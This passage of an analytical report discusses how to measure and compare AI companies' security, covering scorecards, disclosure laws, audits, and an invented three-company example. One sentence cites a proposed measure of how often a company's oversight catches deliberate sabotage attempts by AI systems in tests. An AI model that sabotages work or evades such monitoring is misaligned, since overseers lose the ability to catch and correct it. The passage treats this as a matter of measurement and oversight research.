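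The technical step in his argument is less certain. One commenter replied that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to resist such attackers, and took it as a sign that existing data centres fell short. That inference is reasonable, but a paper recommending better defences doesn't show that the current ones would fail.

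Another objection in the discussion may matter more in practice, because it doesn't depend on a large company committing a crime. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A commenter argued that if the exclusion covered many of Anthropic's technical staff, it was hard to see how the company could be highly protected against organised criminals, whom it still promised to stop. Anthropic could answer this by showing that a stolen account is not enough to copy the weights, for example because a second person has to approve any large transfer.

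The Anthropic commenter promised to push for clearer wording, but also said that such detailed commitments were probably a bad idea. Three months later, Anthropic removed the whole ASL-3 security standard from its policy. That made future disputes over the wording less likely, but it didn't settle whether someone with the physical access Habryka described could read files on the machines that run Claude. Neither staff numbers nor an ordinary penetration test of Anthropic's own network would settle this. A direct test would be to put a harmless marked file on a cloud machine set up like those that run Claude, give skilled testers that physical access, and see whether they could read the file.

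## How to compare companies

Customers, investors and regulators have to choose between AI companies, even though staffing figures and breach counts can't rank them reliably. Several organisations publish scorecards that might help, but these contain little about company security. A company's position can also depend as much on how the publisher handles secrecy as on the company's defences.

### How published scorecards treat security

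The Future of Life Institute leaves security investment out of its Summer 2026 index because the information is "rarely disclosed publicly". It looks instead at a different subject, how companies assess the cyber risks that their models pose.

Of the index's 37 indicators, the one on bug bounties is the closest to a measure of company security, but it deals mainly with jailbreaks and other flaws in model behaviour. The bounty at xAI (now SpaceXAI) instead covers ordinary security flaws and excludes model behaviour. According to spring 2025 figures in the institute's evidence, xAI usually assessed a report within about a day and resolved it within about three weeks. Someone comparing companies' security would want exactly this kind of figure, but the index has none for Anthropic or OpenAI. Reviewers also have little reason, under the index's definition of the indicator, to give xAI credit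 for its response times.

Bounties also carry little weight in the overall grade, which is the average of six domains. They are one of six indicators in their domain, so if a reviewer weighted those indicators equally, bounties would account for about 3% of the grade.

The institute also surveyed the companies about the outsiders who test their models, and five of the nine replied. It asked whether each tester had financial ties to the company, shared governance with it or depended on its business. OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as free of all three. It listed Irregular, the firm behind the faulty test environments of 2026, as having no governance ties, but did not list it as free of financial ties or business dependence. Such answers make it easier to judge a tester's independence, though these testers were testing OpenAI's models, not its network.

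An older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored company security directly. It split the promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two concern bounties, and three concern the protection of model weights: general security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

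Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each, and only Anthropic had documented an insider-risk programme. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its main text, but only 17% fits the other results. It corresponds to 8 of the 48 available points, which would be six for the three leaders and one each for the other two companies that scored. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points, so one of those two companies would need full marks, which the paper says nobody got.

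The average score for bug bounties was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found these low scores especially surprising because a company that runs a bounty has good reason to publicise it.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores what the companies promise in writing. For its latest full study, Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Protection against model theft is part of one of four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the ASL-3 security standard and the staffing range, so it doesn't apply to the policy that replaced that version in February 2026.

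Scorecards can disagree about the same companies. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They explain that their own study rewards explicit commitments, of which Meta's framework has more, while other scorecards also count factors such as published safety research. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which company was safer. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so it was more than a year old by October 2026.

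### What to do when a company says nothing

The scorecards also differ in how they treat missing information:

| Scorecard | Evidence | How it treats silence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024 | Scores it as zero |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety frameworks | Scores it as zero |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, press reports and survey answers, up to June 2026 | Leaves it to each reviewer |

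Wang and colleagues give a zero when they don't find enough public evidence that a company kept a promise, and they accept that the company may have kept it without saying so. For example, OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats. Later news that it had dismissed members of its insider risk team showed that it had such a team, although OpenAI may have set it up after 2024.

It's also unclear how to score a company on a promise that barely applies to it. The same study gave full marks for watermarking to companies that made no audio or image models. It apparently made no such allowance for weight security, even though it says this promise suited some companies badly because they largely didn't develop models. Meta also scored zero on weight security, but it had less to protect because it was then publishing the weights of its leading models for anyone to download.

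Leaving the decision to reviewers avoids a crude rule but produces inconsistent results. When the Future of Life Institute asked its panel about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, some reviewers said there was little to evaluate, and others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. One reviewer could treat the lack of information as a failure and another could find it mildly reassuring.

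Economists have an argument for treating a company's silence about its security as failure. Suppose companies' security quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. If outsiders assumed that silent companies were average, every company above 50 would publish its score. The silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst had any reason to stay silent.

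But publishing security information isn't free, because it may help attackers. Suppose it costs a company the equivalent of c points, and every company below some cut-off t stays silent. The silent companies average t/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by switching, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If c is 30, companies that score below 60 stay silent, and their scores average 30. Assigning them all a zero would underrate them on average, while assigning them 50 would overrate them. If c is 50 or more, no company publishes anything, so outsiders learn nothing from a company's silence.

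How harshly to judge a company's silence should depend on what it is withholding. A total headcount would help attackers very little, so a company that refuses to publish one deserves some suspicion. The average time that simulated intruders went unnoticed is more sensitive, so a company has a better excuse for keeping it secret. Rivals' disclosures are a useful guide to what a company can safely publish. Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three weight-security indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could say more without much danger.

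### What the law makes companies disclose

None of the main disclosure rules requires an AI company to publish its security headcount or its testing budget. They mostly require descriptions of what the company does:

| Rule | On security | On outside tests and audits |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | State which attackers the defences should stop, and protect unreleased weights against them | Use independent evaluators for models, with some exceptions |
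| California's SB 53 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights | Publish how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Follow the company's published framework | Annual outside audit from 2028 |
| US securities rules | Describe how the company manages cyber risk | Say whether the company uses outside assessors |

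The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. The code, which is the most detailed of these rules on security, requires signatories to name the kinds of attacker they mean to stop. This resembles choosing a level on RAND's scale. The code also lists ways to check the defences, including outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. But signatories send most of the detail to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

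Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. They may redact passages for security reasons if they explain why. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

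These laws also differ on whether a company must report a theft of its weights. Signatories of the EU code have to report a theft to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and kept it for its own research, the company would have to report the theft under the EU code but not under California's law, so the theft would not appear in a count of incidents reported in California.

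Illinois goes furthest on audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, plus any other material the auditor reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

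The auditor mainly judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework. A vague framework is easy to comply with. If it promises only "appropriate" protection for the company's model weights, an honest auditor could approve security that would not meet a competitor's stricter framework.

Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, companies listed in the United States must describe each year how they manage serious cyber risks, whether they use outside assessors, and who on the board and in management is responsible. They must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a retired model that no longer earned money could endanger the public without being important to investors, so the company might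 not have to disclose it.

Anthropic moved closer to being covered by those rules on 26 October 2026, when it filed its S-1, the prospectus required before a company sells shares to the American public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus warns of state-sponsored hackers, insiders, people who take jobs at Anthropic under false identities to get at its secrets, and outsiders who pressure employees into sharing sensitive data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, highlights a much broader warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

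These passages show which threats Anthropic has thought about, but they give little evidence of how well it can resist them. Companies planning to go public commonly publish long lists of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, observed in the CBS News report. A long list also helps protect a company if investors later sue.

A prospectus can also mislead readers about a company's commitment to safety. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do this, because investors may not want to hear how much profit it would give up.

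The filing is more useful as a source of denominators for security spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. It also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the rising value of Anthropic's shares, which forced the company to revalue notes linked to them. Security spending as a percentage of profit would be meaningless in such a year, and fast-growing sales could distort it as a percentage of revenue.

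### A comparison of three invented companies

Suppose a government wants to compare three developers. Alder is a stand-alone laboratory, and Birch is a division of a large cloud company. Both keep their model weights secret. Cedar publishes the weights of its finished models for anyone to download.

The government first defines security staff as people whose main job is to protect the company's systems, weights, data or buildings. It counts them as full-time equivalents, averaged over the year, and excludes people who build safeguards against misuse. In both the security total and the total workforce, it counts contractors and staff shared with a parent company only for the time they spend on the developer.

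Alder and Cedar can easily say how many security staff they have. Birch has 2,500 employees of its own, including 60 in security. Its parent says that another 190 security staff "support" Birch, but not how much of their time they spend on it. The parent's published organisation chart shows that 40 of them work for Birch full-time. Birch's total security staff is therefore between 100 and 250.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
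|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 200 | 100–250 | 30 |
| Workforce | 4,000 | 2,540–2,690 | 500 |
| Security staff as a share of the workforce | 5.0% | 3.9–9.3% | 6.0% |
| People who can access unreleased weights | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| Security staff per 100 people with that access | 50 | 25–63 | 20 |

Security staff make up a larger share of the workforce at Cedar than at Alder, but Alder has two and a half times as many security staff for each person who can access unreleased weights. Both calculations are correct, and the ranking changes only because the denominator does. Birch could come first or last by share of the workforce, and first or second by security staff per person with access.

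The right denominator depends on the threat. It is the whole workforce for fake emails and the people with access to the weights for theft by insiders. Some work, such as building an isolated network, takes about the same effort at any company. Cedar's 30 could be too few for that work, even though its percentage is the higher of the two known.

Cedar also has different things to protect. Its published models are free to download, so nobody needs to steal them, and the EU code's security duties for a model end once its developer publishes the weights. Cedar still has to guard its research methods and unfinished models. It also has to prevent tampering with the files it publishes, because a hidden flaw would spread to everyone who downloaded them and Cedar couldn't recall the copies.

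The government then adds the other measures and rates the evidence. "Claimed" means only the company says so. "Documented" means outsiders can read a dated, detailed record, such as a tester's letter that states the scope. "Checked" means someone independent has compared the figure with the underlying records or repeated the work.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Weights, methods, users' chats | The same, on its parent's servers | Methods, unfinished models, the integrity of published files |
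| Security staff | 200 (claimed) | 100–250 (partly documented) | 30 (checked) |
| Last outside test that covered unreleased weights | 8 months ago (documented) | Unknown | 3 months ago (checked) |
| Simulated attacks that defenders noticed | 6 of 10 (claimed) | Unknown | No such exercises (documented) |
| Serious flaws fixed within 90 days of a report | 45 of 50, or 90% (claimed) | 68–93% (documented) | 18 of 20, or 90% (checked) |

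Birch's range in the last row comes from 40 serious reports, all at least 90 days old. Public records show that it fixed 27 on time and 3 late, but don't show what happened to the other 10. Its rate is 27 of 40, or 68%, if it fixed none of those 10 on time, and 37 of 40, or 93%, if it fixed them all on time. A scorer who counts the 10 unknown reports as failures would put Birch last with 68%, while one who drops them would get 27 of 30 and a three-way tie at 90%.

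The range is less satisfying than either number, but it shows what the government should ask next. Asking Birch about its parent's staff and the ten missing reports would resolve more uncertainty than spending another month refining the figures for Alder and Cedar. The government could also give Birch a reason to answer by using the bottom of each range when it awards contracts.

Evidence grades should stay separate from the figures. Nobody has checked Alder's claimed 90%, but cutting it to, say, 70% would make a guess look like a measurement, since the true figure could equally be 90% or 40%.

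### Why a profile is safer than a single score

RAND warned that strength in one area of security doesn't make up for a gap in another, but combining the areas into a single score can hide the gap. Suppose one company scores 90 for network defence, 90 for repairing flaws and 10 for insider threats, and a second scores 60 for all three. The first has the higher average, 63 to 60, but would be the easier target for a rival willing to bribe an engineer.

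Ranking companies by their lowest score would fix that problem, but a company's rank would then depend entirely on one score, which might come from the least reliable measure or from a question the company refused to answer.

Users of a comparison also care about different things. A hospital that sends patient records to a chatbot needs to know how well the company protects customer data, while a defence ministry may worry more about foreign spies copying the model's weights. If the scorer combines everything into a single score, neither can recover the information it needs. With a profile like the one above, each can look at the rows that matter to it.

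Single scores have the advantage that people notice them. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that an index ranking technology companies' respect for digital rights gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that helped their cause. A table of ranges is unlikely to make headlines. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the full profile along with a few clear failures, such as having no outside test in the past year of the systems that hold the model weights. Reporters could cite those failures, and nobody would have to add up measures that don't belong together.

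### Sharing figures without helping attackers

A company could give its most sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for a related problem, tracking how much AI research companies have handed over to AI. They propose 14 measures and rate the sensitivity of each. One is the share of deliberate sabotage attempts by AI systems that a company's oversight catches in tests. They rate its sensitivity as low to moderate because an overall percentage reveals much less than a breakdown by method of attack. They also warn that companies with good results might publish them while others keep quiet.

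The same approach would work for security. Companies could publish the number of security staff, the date and scope of their last penetration test, and the share of flaws they fixed on time. They could give the regulator their detection times and the share of simulated attacks that nobody noticed. Details of an unfixed flaw that exposes the model weights should probably never leave the company's premises, even for a regulator.

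Confidential reporting is also risky, because a regulator that collects the weaknesses of every leading AI company becomes an excellent target for spies. The SEC admitted in 2017 that hackers had broken into its filing system and might have used unpublished company information to trade shares. The public also has to trust that the regulator understands the reports and will act on them. Requiring summaries instead of technical details would reduce the damage from a leak but make it harder for the regulator to spot a false claim.

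Industry totals reveal less about each company. Chan and colleagues suggest them as one possible form of government reporting, and California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of serious AI incidents from 2027. Companies can calculate a total without telling anyone their own figures. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 200, 150 and 30 security staff. Alder adds a secret random number, say 5,000, to its figure and passes 5,200 to Birch. Birch adds 150 and passes 5,350 to Cedar, which adds 30 and returns 5,380 to Alder. Alder subtracts 5,000 and announces the total of 380.

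With so few companies, however, a total can still reveal a lot about each one. Cedar can subtract its own figure to learn that the other two have 350 between them. If Alder has already published its 200, Cedar can work out Birch's figure exactly. If a fourth company joined the next year and nobody else's figure changed, the increase would equal the newcomer's figure. The public can use a total only to judge whether the industry as a whole is improving, not which company is better. Each company can also use it to see roughly how it compares with the average of the others.

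The most promising way to compare named companies is to let auditors see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. Auditors could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Companies already do something similar before mergers, when small, isolated teams examine a rival's secrets and stay out of decisions where they could exploit what they learned.

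Readers of an audit's published conclusion need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so a company that passes an AAL-1 audit can still have worse security than one that fails an AAL-2 audit.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors use | What they could miss |
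|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Mostly the company's own documents and statements, some interviews, and tests of a model | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence, such as samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
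| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its contributors thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels possibly during 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of the many contributors also work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became common.

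Alder's figures show the difference between the first two levels. At AAL-1, an auditor could confirm that Alder has an internal document listing 200 security staff and a policy of fixing serious flaws within 90 days. At AAL-2, the auditor could pick 30 of the 200 at random, check how they spent their time, and retest a sample of the 45 repairs. The auditor might publish only the conclusion that both figures were accurate to within a few percent. Attackers would learn almost nothing from that, but the government could move two of Alder's entries from "claimed" to "checked". If each security employee costs Alder $300,000 a year, a $1 million audit would add less than 2% to the $60 million it already spends on them.

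Even an audit at a high assurance level may not help readers compare companies. The auditors in Illinois will have access to the company's unredacted documents, which is more than many AAL-1 auditors would get, but they will mainly check whether the company did what it had promised. To make comparison useful, auditors would have to ask every company the same questions, using the same definitions, and publish which questions each company declined to answer.
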